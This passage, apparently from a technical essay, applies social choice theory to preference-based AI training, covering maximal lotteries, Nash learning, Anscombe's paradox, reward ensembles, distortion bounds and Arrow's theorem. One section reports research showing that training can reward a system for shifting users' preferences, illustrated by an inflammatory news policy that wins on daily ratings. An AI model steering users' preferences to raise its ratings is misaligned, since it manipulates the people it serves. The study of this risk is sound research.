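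Better training on ordinary labels cannot satisfy the criterion because, as an earlier example showed, we cannot use labels that don't record who gave them to tell this population from one in which B and C share the first places. Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating the target from the share of raters who rank each response first, which requires asking them for their favourites.

It is debatable whether a policy should match preferences at all. If 5% of labels favour a wrong answer to a medical question, a matching policy gives that answer to one user in twenty. Matching makes the most sense when people disagree about taste or values and every available answer is acceptable.

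### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A different approach chooses the distribution by majority rule. Let M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y) be the majority margin of y over z. A distribution p is a **maximal lottery** if no distribution q beats it in expected margin:

$$\sum_{y,z}p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z)\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every }q.$$

It is enough to check this against each single response, because the result for any q is an average of those results. Take a cycle in which two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Every margin is one third. If the lottery gives the responses probabilities a, b and c, the conditions against A, B and C are

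$$\frac{c-b}{3}\ge 0,\qquad \frac{a-c}{3}\ge 0,\qquad \frac{b-a}{3}\ge 0.$$

Together they require c ≥ b ≥ a ≥ c, so all three probabilities equal one third.

When the margins in a three-way cycle differ, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier near-duplicate example, X beat Y with 64%, Y beat Z with 64%, and Z beat X with 55%, so X and Z each get about 42% and Y gets about 15%. Adding an exact copy of Z leaves the probabilities of X and Y unchanged and divides Z's share between the copies, whereas the same copy changed the winner under Bradley-Terry training.

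The guarantee does not extend to near-clones, as Halpern and colleagues note in their survey. Suppose A beats B by 50.01% to 49.99%, so the lottery always returns A. If a developer adds a paraphrase of B that differs just enough to beat both A and B by the same margin, the lottery will always return the paraphrase. However similar the paraphrase is to B, this can happen if the contest between A and B is close enough. But if the original lottery is unique, a sufficiently close paraphrase will change the other responses' probabilities only slightly.

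Maximal lotteries randomise only when majorities conflict or tie. If there is a Condorcet winner, they return it every time, even if it wins each contest by 51 to 49. They therefore don't help a developer who worries about preference collapse, because they never return the answers that the 49% prefer.

**Nash learning from human feedback** applies the idea to policies. Instead of scoring single responses, it uses a model that predicts the winner of any pair. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate against other policies:

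$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

With a single prompt, a finite list of responses and no KL penalty, the solution to Nash learning is a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this that counts indifference as half a win. For open-ended text, developers approximate the solution through self-play, in which the policy competes against responses from its earlier versions. Nash learning also has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility among methods that use anonymous Bradley-Terry labels.

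Developers usually add a KL penalty for both competing policies. With two responses and a reference policy that gives them equal probability, the odds of y against z are then exp((p − ½)/τ). At τ = 0.1, a 51% majority gets its answer 52.5% of the time and a 70% majority gets it 88% of the time. Ordinary training at the same τ gave these majorities their answers 60% and 99.98% of the time. Much of the difference comes from scale, since win rates stay between 0 and 1 while scores have no limit.

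Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the approach on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by asking it for its favourite of three colours. They generated 2,048 comparisons from each simulated population. In the first population, two people out of five ranked the colours red, green, blue, and the other three ranked them blue, red, green. Ordinary RLHF made the model answer red almost every time, as the Borda rule predicts, while self-play training made it answer blue, the majority's favourite. When the researchers removed green from the choices, the RLHF model switched to blue and the self-play model still answered blue. With a population whose majority preferences formed a cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, and the RLHF model settled on green, apparently by chance. The results match the theory closely, but the test used one prompt and one-word answers, so it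 gives little evidence of how well self-play finds the equilibrium for open-ended text.

### When most people lose on most prompts

Nash learning averages win rates over prompts. If nothing restricts the policy, it therefore settles each prompt separately, as unrestricted reward training does. A series of individually fair votes can still have an unwelcome total. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give an example with five voters and three issues. Here it is with raters who want either a short or a long answer to each of three prompts:

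| Rater | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompts on which the majority agrees with the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Long | Long | 1 |
| 2 | Long | Short | Long | 1 |
| 3 | Long | Long | Short | 1 |
| 4 | Short | Short | Short | 3 |
| 5 | Short | Short | Short | 3 |

Short answers win every prompt by three votes to two, but raters 1, 2 and 3 each get the answer they want on only one prompt out of three. In a vote between whole policies, these three would choose the policy that always gives long answers, even though a majority prefers the short answer on every prompt. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) credits this paradox to the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe.

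Always giving short answers satisfies 9 of the 15 individual preferences, and always giving long ones satisfies 6. Which policy is better depends on whether we count satisfied preferences or satisfied people, so the example doesn't prove that majority voting on each prompt is a mistake.

Randomising reduces the conflict, but raters get their preferred answer less often on average. A policy that matches preferences would give the short answer 60% of the time on each prompt. Raters 1 to 3 would then get their preferred answer about 47% of the time instead of 33%, but the average over all five would fall from 60% to 52%.

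Anscombe's paradox, in which more than half of the people disagree with the majority answer on most prompts, cannot occur if the average majority across prompts is at least three-quarters. If the paradox did occur, the average majority would be below ½ × ½ + ½ × 1, or 75%, even if everyone else always agreed with the majority answer. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports that the paradox also cannot occur if no two people differ on as many as 41.4% of the issues.

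Real raters may be close to the three-quarters limit. The contractors who labeled OpenAI's 2022 data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. That implies an average majority between 73% and 84%, depending on how unevenly the disagreement was spread. The paradox was therefore unlikely across the whole data set, but it could easily have occurred within a group of contested prompts.

The problem gets harder when people care about different prompts, and most users care mainly about the prompts they send. Baharav and colleagues show that if everyone gives the prompts the same weights, there is always a policy that agrees with the majority on prompts carrying more than half of the total weight and doesn't lose a vote against its exact opposite. If the population has even two different sets of weights, every policy that doesn't lose to its opposite can be arbitrarily far from the majority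 answers. Even with equal weights, deciding whether any policy beats or ties all others is computationally intractable in the worst case.

### Voting on whole policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) treat whole policies as the alternatives. An agent acts in a known environment with a finite number of states, and each person has a different reward function. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. A person's expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

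Adding up everyone's rewards makes the result depend on the scale of each person's reward function, so doubling one person's rewards could change the chosen policy. Rankings don't depend on scale, but there are infinitely many policies to rank. Alamdari and colleagues therefore define a policy's rank for a person as the fraction of the polytope, by volume, that the person likes less.

With one prompt and two responses, a policy is just the probability q of producing y. If 60% of people prefer y and 40% prefer z, three rules that Alamdari and colleagues adapt give three different answers:

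| Rule | How it works | Chosen q |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Maximises the average rank, 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) | 1 |
| Proportional veto core | Lets any x% of people veto the x% of policies they like least | 0.6 |
| Quantile fairness | Maximises the lowest rank that anyone gives the policy | 0.5 |

Under the veto rule, the larger group vetoes every q below 0.6 and the smaller group vetoes every q above it, which leaves only q = 0.6, the policy that matches preferences. Alamdari and colleagues found in their experiments that quantile fairness did especially well on measures of fairness. They also give efficient algorithms for the veto core and quantile fairness, while Borda is computationally hard and requires integer programming.

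Measuring by volume brings back the clone problem. If we add a second version of y that everyone considers equal to the first, the policies form a triangle instead of a line. Policies that rarely produce z now take up a larger share of the space, so the veto rule gives the two versions of y a combined probability of √0.6, or about 77%, even though no one's preferences have changed. The method also requires everyone's reward function and a manageable list of states, and neither is available for a language model that writes open-ended text.

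### Several reward models instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small weighted collection, called an ensemble. The ensemble is **pairwise calibrated** if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one response equals the share of raters who prefer it. No single reward model can achieve this in the 55–45 population, but an ensemble can if it gives weight 0.55 to a reward model that ranks A over B over C and weight 0.45 to one that ranks B over C over A.

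Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is intractable in the worst case, even for one prompt with known win rates, but on the order of 1/ε reward models are enough for an average squared error of ε. This follows from random sampling. If we choose k raters at random and give each one's own reward function equal weight, the share of functions that rank one response above another has variance at most 1/(4k) for any pair. With 25 functions, the average squared error is therefore at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of at most ten percentage points.

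This argument proves that small ensembles exist but doesn't show how to find them, since nobody observes the raters' reward functions. Halpern and colleagues instead train reward models one at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones. Their ensembles had a lower calibration error than any single reward model could achieve. Beating a single model is a modest test where people disagree, because a single model predicts that everyone will prefer the same response. When people split 60–40, its squared error is at least 0.16.

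A calibrated ensemble might contain a reward model that most people would find extreme. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing such outliers increases the ensemble's error by a limited amount, but their bounds are loose. If the ensemble's typical error is one percentage point, their theorem allows up to a tenth of the total weight to be removed while keeping the error below 11 points. With those settings, a reward model counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with raters at a rate above 11 times the lowest possible rate plus 12 percentage points.

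The ensemble also might not contain the raters' real opinions, because different populations can produce the same unlinked labels. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim for any ensemble that matches the labels.

A developer who trains a separate policy for each reward model can use them in several ways. The system can show users the answers from all the policies, combine those answers into one statement, pick the policy that fits a user's stated preference, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. In the example above, drawing at random would give A 55% of the time and B 45%, which satisfies group preference matching.

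### Personalised answers

Letting each user have their own policy removes the assumption that everyone shares one outcome. In the example of Anscombe's paradox, all five raters could then get the length they want on every prompt without a vote.

Some disagreements are about more than what a person wants to read. If someone asks for help with an insulting message or a dangerous chemical, the answer affects people who did not ask, and their preferences count too. A team that works on one document, or a class that uses one tutor, needs a common answer. New users need a default before the system has learned anything about them.

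Users are also subject to the same limits on how far the model will adapt. Personalisation can narrow the range of information people see and reinforce what they already believe, which is one reason Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues keep their ensembles small. People will disagree about where to set the limits, so personalisation replaces many small collective decisions with a few larger ones.

### When the choice depends on the pair

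Classical rankings assume that a voter's opinion of A against B does not depend on how the question is put. Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that raters may favour whichever response they see first. Suppose raters pick the first response without thinking 20% of the time. If B always comes first, its share against A in the 55–45 population rises from 45% to 56%, so B appears to have the majority. If the order is random, B's share is only 46%, because the bias shrinks every margin by a fifth without changing its direction. Borda rankings, Copeland rankings and maximal lotteries then stay the same.

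Randomising the order does not help when the content of one response changes how raters see the other. A response of medium length may seem thorough beside a short one and careless beside a long one. A rater could then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without making a mistake.

Labels can sometimes reveal such effects. In any ranking, at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" are true, so in a population of consistent raters the three win rates add up to at most 2. If each were 70%, the total would be 2.1, and no mixture of rankings could have produced the labels. Random errors could not explain the excess, because they pull win rates towards 50%.

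The link between Bradley-Terry training and Borda survives context effects, because its proof uses only the win rates, whatever produced them. The same is true of the links to Copeland and to maximal lotteries. Results that depend on each rater having a fixed utility for each response do not survive. These include the unanimity theorems for linear social choice and the methods for estimating average utility. Context effects also make it less clear what the labels mean. Users normally see only one answer, so a preference that appears only in a side-by-side comparison may not matter to them.

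### Repeated rounds of training

A developer can repeat the whole process, using the trained policy as the next reference policy. If the scores stay the same, k rounds give

$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(k\,r(y)/\tau\big).$$

Ten rounds with τ = 1 therefore have the same effect as one round with τ = 0.1. The penalty limits only the change since the previous round, so even if it looks strong in each round, a 60% majority still ends up with 98% of the answers.

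If the developer also collects new labels on responses from the latest policy, training can end at the Condorcet winner even though each round follows the Borda rule. In the 55–45 population, with equal starting shares of A, B and C, exact win rates and τ = 1, the first round favours B and cuts C from 33% to 12% of the responses. The second cuts C to under 3%. As the earlier calculation showed, A has the highest Borda score when C's share is below 10%, so training favours A from the third round onwards. A, the Condorcet winner, overtakes B in the sixth round and reaches about 99% of the responses after 28 rounds.

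A Condorcet cycle has no such end point. Once A becomes the most common, C gets the highest score in the next round because it beats A. C then becomes more common, which favours B, and the policy keeps moving around the cycle.

### Preferences that change

Opinions can also shift between rounds for reasons unrelated to the model. If the group that ranks A, B, C shrinks from 55% to 45%, the majority winner changes from A to B, and a maximal lottery goes from always returning A to always returning B. The Borda winner is B in both cases. If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from both periods, A and B appear exactly tied, although they were tied in neither period. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest updating the model continuously as society's preferences change, while guarding against sudden jumps and attempts to manipulate the updates.

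A greater difficulty is that the AI model itself can change what people want. Carroll and colleagues study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They replace the single fixed reward function in the standard model of a decision-making agent with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's current preferences and the agent's actions can change θ. The same event can therefore be good under one θ and bad under another. They show that existing alignment methods may systematically give an AI system an incentive to influence people in questionable ways.

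A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user values a sober news summary at 2 and an inflammatory one at 1. After reading one inflammatory summary, the user's values change to 0 and 3. Over ten days, two policies produce these totals:

| Policy | By the user's original values | By the user's values on each day |
|---|---|---|
| Always sober | 20 | 20 |
| Always inflammatory | 10 | 28 |

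Training on daily ratings favours the inflammatory policy, even though the user would have rejected it at the start. Asking the user at the end does not show which policy is better, because by then the user would approve of whichever one had been used.

In an election, the profile exists before the rule chooses a winner, but here the chosen policy helps to determine the profile, so a voting rule has no fixed input. One could treat the person's earlier and later selves as two voters with opposite rankings, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each self and whether to count preferences that the model created.

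## How much average satisfaction is lost when only comparisons are seen

Anonymous labels cannot reliably show which response has the highest average utility, but a developer might accept one that comes close. **Distortion** measures how far short a rule or training method can fall. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility.

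### The classical bound

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 for elections in which voters have utilities but report only rankings. Even under the usual assumption that each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1, the loss in average utility can be very large.

Suppose there are 10,000 alternatives, and 100 of them are each the first choice of 1% of voters. Any rule, including one that picks at random, must give at least one of these 100 a probability of 1% or less. The voters who rank that alternative first may value it at 1 and everything else at zero, while the other 99% value every alternative at 0.0001. Choosing that alternative would give an average utility of about 0.0101, while the rule gives at most about 0.0002, roughly a fiftieth as much.

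With m alternatives, the same construction makes every rule lose at least a factor proportional to √m, and the best randomised rules lose no more than that order. Deterministic rules lose a factor of order m² at best. Plurality, which picks the alternative with the most first places and ignores the rest of each ranking, achieves this.

Borda and Copeland have no finite bound, as Alipour and Goyal (2026) recall in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*. Suppose three equal groups have different favourites and all rank B second. B wins under both rules, but everyone could value their favourite at 1 and B at 0.

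A prompt has a practically unlimited number of responses, so a guarantee that weakens with the square root of that number is useless for AI training. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) avoids this dependence by assuming more about utilities. It treats a person's utility for a response as a weighted sum of the response's d features, and requires each response's features and each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. The best randomised rule then loses a factor of order √d in average satisfaction, however many responses there are. For an embedding with 768 features, √d is still about 28.

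### Why noise helps

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get a much better bound without assuming anything about features. They assume instead that people choose noisily. Each person i has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers y to z with probability

$$P_i(y\succ z)=\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y)-u_i(z))\big).$$

The **choice sharpness**, η, determines how strongly utilities affect labels. Someone who values one response at 0 and another at 1 picks the worse one 27% of the time if η = 1, and 0.7% if η = 5.

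Noise is usually a nuisance, but here it carries information, because people slip more often when they have little at stake. Recall the two populations in which 60 people prefer y and 40 prefer z. Without noise they produce identical labels. At η = 5 they are easy to tell apart:

| The 60 who prefer y | The 40 who prefer z | Average change from choosing y | Labels for y, no noise | Labels for y, η = 5 |
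|---|---|---|---|---|
| gain 0.1 | lose 0.9 | −0.30 | 60% | 38% |
| gain 0.9 | lose 0.1 | +0.50 | 60% | 74% |

As η rises further, both populations move back towards 60%. The information about intensity is also imperfect at any η, because the logistic curve flattens out and makes large differences look smaller than they are.

### A bound that ignores the number of responses

If the curve were a straight line, win rates would reveal average utilities exactly. Gölz and colleagues' idea is to trap the curve between straight lines. Two slopes matter. The curve is steepest when the utilities are equal, where its slope is s₁ = η/4. The line from that point to the largest possible difference has the smaller slope s₂ = σ(η) − ½. Writing U(y) for the population's average utility for y, they prove that

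$$s_2\,U(y)-s_1\,U(z)\;\le\;P(y\succ z)-\tfrac12\;\le\;s_1\,U(y)-s_2\,U(z).$$

The right-hand side holds for each person separately. If they like y at least as much as z, the curve lies below its steepest tangent, so their probability of choosing y exceeds ½ by at most s₁(u(y) − u(z)). Otherwise, the probability falls short of ½ by at least s₂(u(z) − u(y)). Since s₂ ≤ s₁ and utilities are not negative, the bound holds in both cases. It still holds after averaging over people because it is linear in utilities.

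The guarantee for Nash learning now takes two lines. Its policy p wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy, including the best possible one, q. So 0 ≤ s₁U(p) − s₂U(q), and therefore

$$\frac{U(q)}{U(p)}\;\le\;\frac{s_1}{s_2}=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

Nash learning's worst-case bound is about 1.08 at η = 1 and 2.53 at η = 5, regardless of the number of responses. If people choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, η is about 4.6, and Nash learning delivers at least 43% of the achievable average. Gölz and colleagues call this "a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee", which is fair when compared with a bound of order √m.

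No method can guarantee more if each person supplies one label and there are many responses. Let η = 5. Suppose 2.47% of people value response X at 1 and every other response at zero, and the rest value X at zero and every other response at 0.01. The first group almost always chooses X, and the second leans very slightly against it. At these shares the two effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. X has an average utility of 0.0247 and every other response has 0.0098, so X is 2.53 times as good. But the labels don't distinguish it from the others, so a method can only guess. A random guess loses a factor of 2.2 on average with ten responses and 2.5 with 100.

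A second label from each person would help to find the enthusiasts, since they choose X both times, but the method would have to link each person's answers. It would also have to favor X even when X is a Condorcet loser, meaning a response that loses to every other by majority. A tiny change to the example makes X one, and many people would find it odd to pick such a response. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies, however many labels each person gives, to any rule that picks a Condorcet loser with probability at most 1/m, including Borda and maximal lotteries. To do better, a developer has to be willing to use a rule that sometimes overrides every majority for a small group that cares a lot.

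### Borda, Copeland and random raters

Without a KL penalty, reward training puts everything on the Borda winner. Borda's distortion is now finite, but it is worse than that of maximal lotteries, the voting rule behind Nash learning:

| η | Maximal lotteries (the best possible) | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

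The gap exists because Borda compares its winner and the best response only with the sampled competitors, not with each other, so the error from treating the curve as a line can enter twice. Gölz and colleagues accordingly proved an upper bound of (s₁/s₂)², which grows with η². Alipour and Goyal later proved a bound of 2s₁/s₂, which grows only in proportion to η. Their bound is smaller only when η is above about 3.8, so the table uses whichever bound is smaller at each η. Their proof weights all competitors equally, but it should carry over to uneven sampling, since adding copies of a response has the same effect as sampling it more often.

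Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for Copeland, the rule that describes training on majority verdicts. They also show that a deterministic rule that rounds win rates to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 0.625η when η is large, compared with 0.5η for maximal lotteries. Some of the advantage of maximal lotteries therefore comes from randomising.

Random dictatorship, which returns a random rater's favourite, does far worse, with distortion that grows in proportion to the number of responses. Suppose one response out of 1,000 is worth 0.01 to everyone and the rest are worth nothing. At η = 5 the good response wins 51% of its comparisons with each rival, so Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries all choose it. But raters' noisy first choices are spread almost evenly over all 1,000 responses, so random dictatorship returns the good one only about once in 950 draws.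 Even if the good response were worth 1 to everyone, random dictatorship would return it only 13% of the time.

The group matching criterion can reduce to random dictatorship. It protects minority tastes, but doing so lowers average utility if people's reported favourites are noisy.

### How a KL limit can make reward training much worse

So far the policy could move anywhere, but real training keeps it near the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues model this as a fixed limit on the KL divergence between the two, and compare the trained policy with the best policy within that limit. Nash learning's guarantee is unchanged, because the proof requires only that the best policy is among the opponents considered and that any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted.

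Reward training has no such protection. Here is a version of their counterexample at η = 5:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to the other 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Z is by far the best response. X beats it only 3.2% of the time, while Y beats it 3.6% of the time because a few people like Y very much. But X wins 71% of direct comparisons with Y.

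Now suppose Z is 1,000 times as common in the comparison data as X or Y. Almost every comparison involving X or Y is then against Z. No set of scores can fit all three win rates, so training fits the win rates against Z and fits the rare comparison between X and Y poorly. Y scores about 0.10 points above X.

This would be harmless without a KL limit, because Z has the highest score and would win anyway. But suppose the reference policy produces X and Y half the time each and almost never produces Z. A KL limit of log 2 is then too tight to make Z common, but loose enough to move all the probability from X to Y or from Y to X. Reward training moves nearly all of it to Y, whereas Nash learning would choose X. The average utility under reward training is about 0.03 when 0.194 was available, which is lower by a factor of about 6.5.

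The loss grows exponentially with η. If the group of enthusiasts is just large enough to put Y ahead, the loss is a factor of about 8.7 at η = 5 and 640 at η = 10. Sharper choices make the contests with Z more one-sided, so a smaller minority is enough to put Y ahead.

Gölz and colleagues also show that reward training can lose an unlimited factor of average utility, at any η, if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently. For example, suppose the responses form a chain and developers compare each one almost exclusively with its neighbours. At each step, many people gain a little and a few lose a lot, so the next response narrowly wins the vote while average utility falls by 1%. The scores rise at every step, so after 500 steps the last response has the highest score, even though average utility has fallen by a factor of about 150.

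They raise the same worry about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' blind comparisons. The leaderboard deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent draws either. Their result shows that the ranking could be badly wrong, but it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

### Does the exponential loss happen in practice?

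The counterexample depends on an extreme mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. For the trained policy to produce Y 99% of the time, the reference policy would have to produce Z with a probability of around 10⁻⁶⁸, even though Z makes up 99.8% of the responses raters saw. Developers usually draw the responses for comparison from the reference policy or something close to it, so a mismatch this large is hard to imagine.

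Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the distribution of responses in the comparison data matches the reference policy. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) answer this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for a version of reward training that clips the scores to a limited range. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. For KL strengths in a range they call representative, distortion is of order ηB, up to logarithmic factors. When the distributions match, it is of order η, the best possible up to a constant. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

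I think this mostly settles the matter in favour of reward training, at least for a developer who samples from the current reference policy. A frequency ratio of ten gives B = 2.3 and a ratio of 1,000 gives 6.9, so moderate mismatches cause some loss, but not a large one. Developers who train on old public data sets, or on responses from other companies' models, have the most reason to worry. "Up to a constant" can also hide a difference that matters, such as the factor of two between Borda and maximal lotteries.

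### What the numbers depend on

Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. In the example with 2.5% enthusiasts, if we halve every utility, add 0.5, and double η to 10, every label keeps the same probability. But X now has an average utility of 0.512 and the other responses have 0.505, so the ratio falls from 2.53 to 1.015. Comparisons don't show where zero lies, so a developer can't tell from a distortion of 2.5 whether users are getting terrible answers or very slightly worse ones. In the original example, the absolute loss was only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

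The guarantee also depends heavily on the common scale. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which rules out populations where a few people have arbitrarily strong preferences. Everyone also has the same η. If η varies between people from 1 to 5, the same argument guarantees only a factor of 5.4 instead of 2.53. On close calls, someone with η = 5 moves the win rate five times as much as someone with η = 1 and the same utilities, so careful raters count for more than careless ones.

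The choice of a logistic curve matters less, because the proof for Nash learning works for any symmetric choice curve that gets steadily flatter as the difference in utility grows, with s₁ and s₂ taken from the new curve. The proof fails only if the curve jumps at zero, as it does for people who never make mistakes. The repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fit such a curve, and the 85% reliability of labels on strong preferences allows a very rough estimate of η. If a strong preference covers the whole utility scale, η is about 1.7 and the guarantee is 1.24. If it covers half the scale, η is about 3.5 and the guarantee is 1.85. The sample is far too small to settle this, but η = 10 looks unlikely for ordinary raters.

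Gölz and colleagues treat one prompt at a time and assume that the policy can answer each prompt independently. If it can, the guarantee also holds for the average over prompts. A real network shares parameters across prompts, and it may be unable to represent a mixture of two policies even when it can represent each of them. In that case, a condition of the proof fails.

The number of responses still affects how much data is needed, because the guarantee assumes accurate win rates for every pair. With 1,000 equally common responses, a million labels give each pair about two. A developer therefore has to predict most win rates from similar pairs, and the bound doesn't account for errors in those predictions. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, reduce the number of labels needed by drawing one response in each pair from the policy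 under training. For m responses and a given accuracy, the number of labels in their bound then grows with m − 1 instead of m(m − 1)/2, which for 1,000 responses means 999 instead of 499,500. Even with this reduction, covering all possible text would take far too many labels.

### Typical losses, and losses for particular groups

Worst cases can be misleading even when the assumptions hold. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) computed exact distortions in ordinary voting for positional scoring rules, which award points according to rank. With few alternatives, the exact values were significantly better than those given by the general formulas and led to different recommendations about which rule to use.

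Brodkey and colleagues prove a sharper bound for people who mostly agree. Let M be the average utility if everyone got their own favourite response, and U\* the average utility of the best single policy. With accurate win rates, Nash learning loses at most

$$\Big(\frac{s_1}{s_2}-1\Big)\,(M-U^*).$$

When η = 5, M = 0.8 and U\* = 0.75, the general guarantee ensures an average utility of at least 0.30, while this one ensures at least 0.67. When everyone shares a favourite that the KL limit allows, the loss disappears. Combining the two bounds also shows that, for η = 5, the absolute loss is at most 0.43 on the 0–1 scale for any population.

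Nash learning's guarantee covers the population's average, so a subgroup can do much worse. A chatbot often has some information about its user, such as their settings or past conversations, and can use it to give different groups different answers. If half of all users value only one response and half value only another, any policy that treats all users the same way gives an average utility of ½, while a policy that uses each user's group can give everyone 1.

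If groups didn't overlap, a developer could run Nash learning separately on each. Real groups do overlap, and K of them can create up to 2ᴷ combinations, each with only a small share of the data. The method of Brodkey and colleagues instead trains one policy for all the groups together. It reaches the same s₁/s₂ guarantee for every group with one label per person. The number of labels it needs grows only with the logarithm of K, but it is also inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so including a rare group requires more labels.

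An experiment tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. The method received one simulated comparison per person, and held-out ratings measured how satisfied people would have been. In the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08 for this method and 1.28 for Nash learning, which ignores groups. Even Nash learning therefore delivered about 78% of the achievable satisfaction for the group it served worst. These losses are small compared with the theoretical worst cases. However, choosing among four coffees avoids nearly everything that makes language models difficult. The comparisons were also simulated from the ratings, so the experiment couldn't test whether real people choose in the way the theory assumes.

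## Whether the impossibility theorems of Arrow, Sen and Gibbard-Satterthwaite apply

The classical impossibility theorems are stricter than distortion bounds, because a rule either meets all their conditions or fails. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) used two of these theorems to argue that no democratic process can align an AI model with everyone's values.

### Mishra's argument

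Mishra assumes the most favourable case, in which the raters represent the users perfectly. Training must still combine their conflicting rankings into one, so it is an aggregation rule and cannot meet all of Arrow's conditions. The economist Amartya Sen proved that respecting unanimous preferences can also conflict with letting people decide private matters for themselves. Mishra concludes that developers should build models for narrower groups and publish the voting rule they use.

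The case for publishing the rule used to combine raters' rankings is strong. In Mishra's example, a Condorcet cycle, 30% of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 has the most first places, but output 1 wins an instant runoff (the paper swaps the two winners). Two companies could therefore hire the same raters but build different models because they used different rules, and outsiders would not know why unless the rules were published.

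The claim that democratic alignment is impossible is stronger than Arrow's theorem, which applies equally to national elections and AI training. Conitzer and colleagues treat the theorem only as a reason to weaken Arrow's independence condition. Dai and Fleisig call it naive to infer that direct public input cannot work, and argue that the properties a voting rule should have depend on the decision. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, add that guarantees like Arrow's conditions usually concern the worst case. A rule violates one of these conditions if it fails on a single preference profile, even one that never occurs in practice.

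### Arrow's conditions in training

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to accept every possible profile of rankings. Bradley-Terry training meets this condition if the reward model can give each response any score, except in cases where the loss has no finite minimum.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule takes complete rankings as input, while raters supply scattered comparisons. The theorem can still apply to training. If the developer knows the exact win rates, the raters' rankings still determine the result, and Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only some of the information in those rankings. If the labels are a random sample, the result is random too, and Qiu's version of the theorem covers that case.

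A reward model gives each response a numerical score, so it always produces a ranking and never a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues note that a theorem similar to Arrow's holds for rules that return only a winner. A developer would therefore face a similar impossibility even if the system only selected a response for the user and never produced a ranking.

A rule that uses chance can meet a probabilistic version of all Arrow's conditions. Random dictatorship does so if it adopts the whole ranking of the rater it draws. The result is then always a ranking and respects every unanimous preference. The chance that A ends up above B is the share of raters who put A above B, whatever they think of C, and no rater is a dictator before the draw. However, the rule sacrifices some average utility, as the previous section describes.

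Maximal lotteries don't avoid Arrow's theorem in the same way. Maura-Rivero and colleagues say their self-play model satisfies independence because it answered blue whether or not green was among the choices, but that result depended on blue being a Condorcet winner. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the lottery returns all three equally often. If the developer removes C, the lottery returns A every time.

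Of Arrow's conditions, ordinary reward training violates independence. In the 55–45 population, 55 raters rank the responses A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A, and training puts B above A. Suppose 36 of the 45 change their ranking to B, A, C. No rater has changed their preference between A and B, but A now beats C by 91 to 9. This raises A's Borda score from 0.55 to 0.73, just above B's 0.725, so training puts A first.

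Training on majority verdicts also violates independence. In the original population, it ranks A above B. If six of the 55 change their ranking from A, B, C to C, A, B, then C beats A by 51 to 49 and the majorities form a cycle. Training then ranks A and B equally, although nobody has changed their preference between them.

It is debatable how bad it is for the collective ranking of responses A and B to depend on where raters place a third response, C. A rater who puts C between B and A gives some weak evidence that the gap between B and A is large, and the Borda rule uses that evidence. But the quality of the evidence depends on the choice of C, and in AI training C is whatever response the developer happened to sample.

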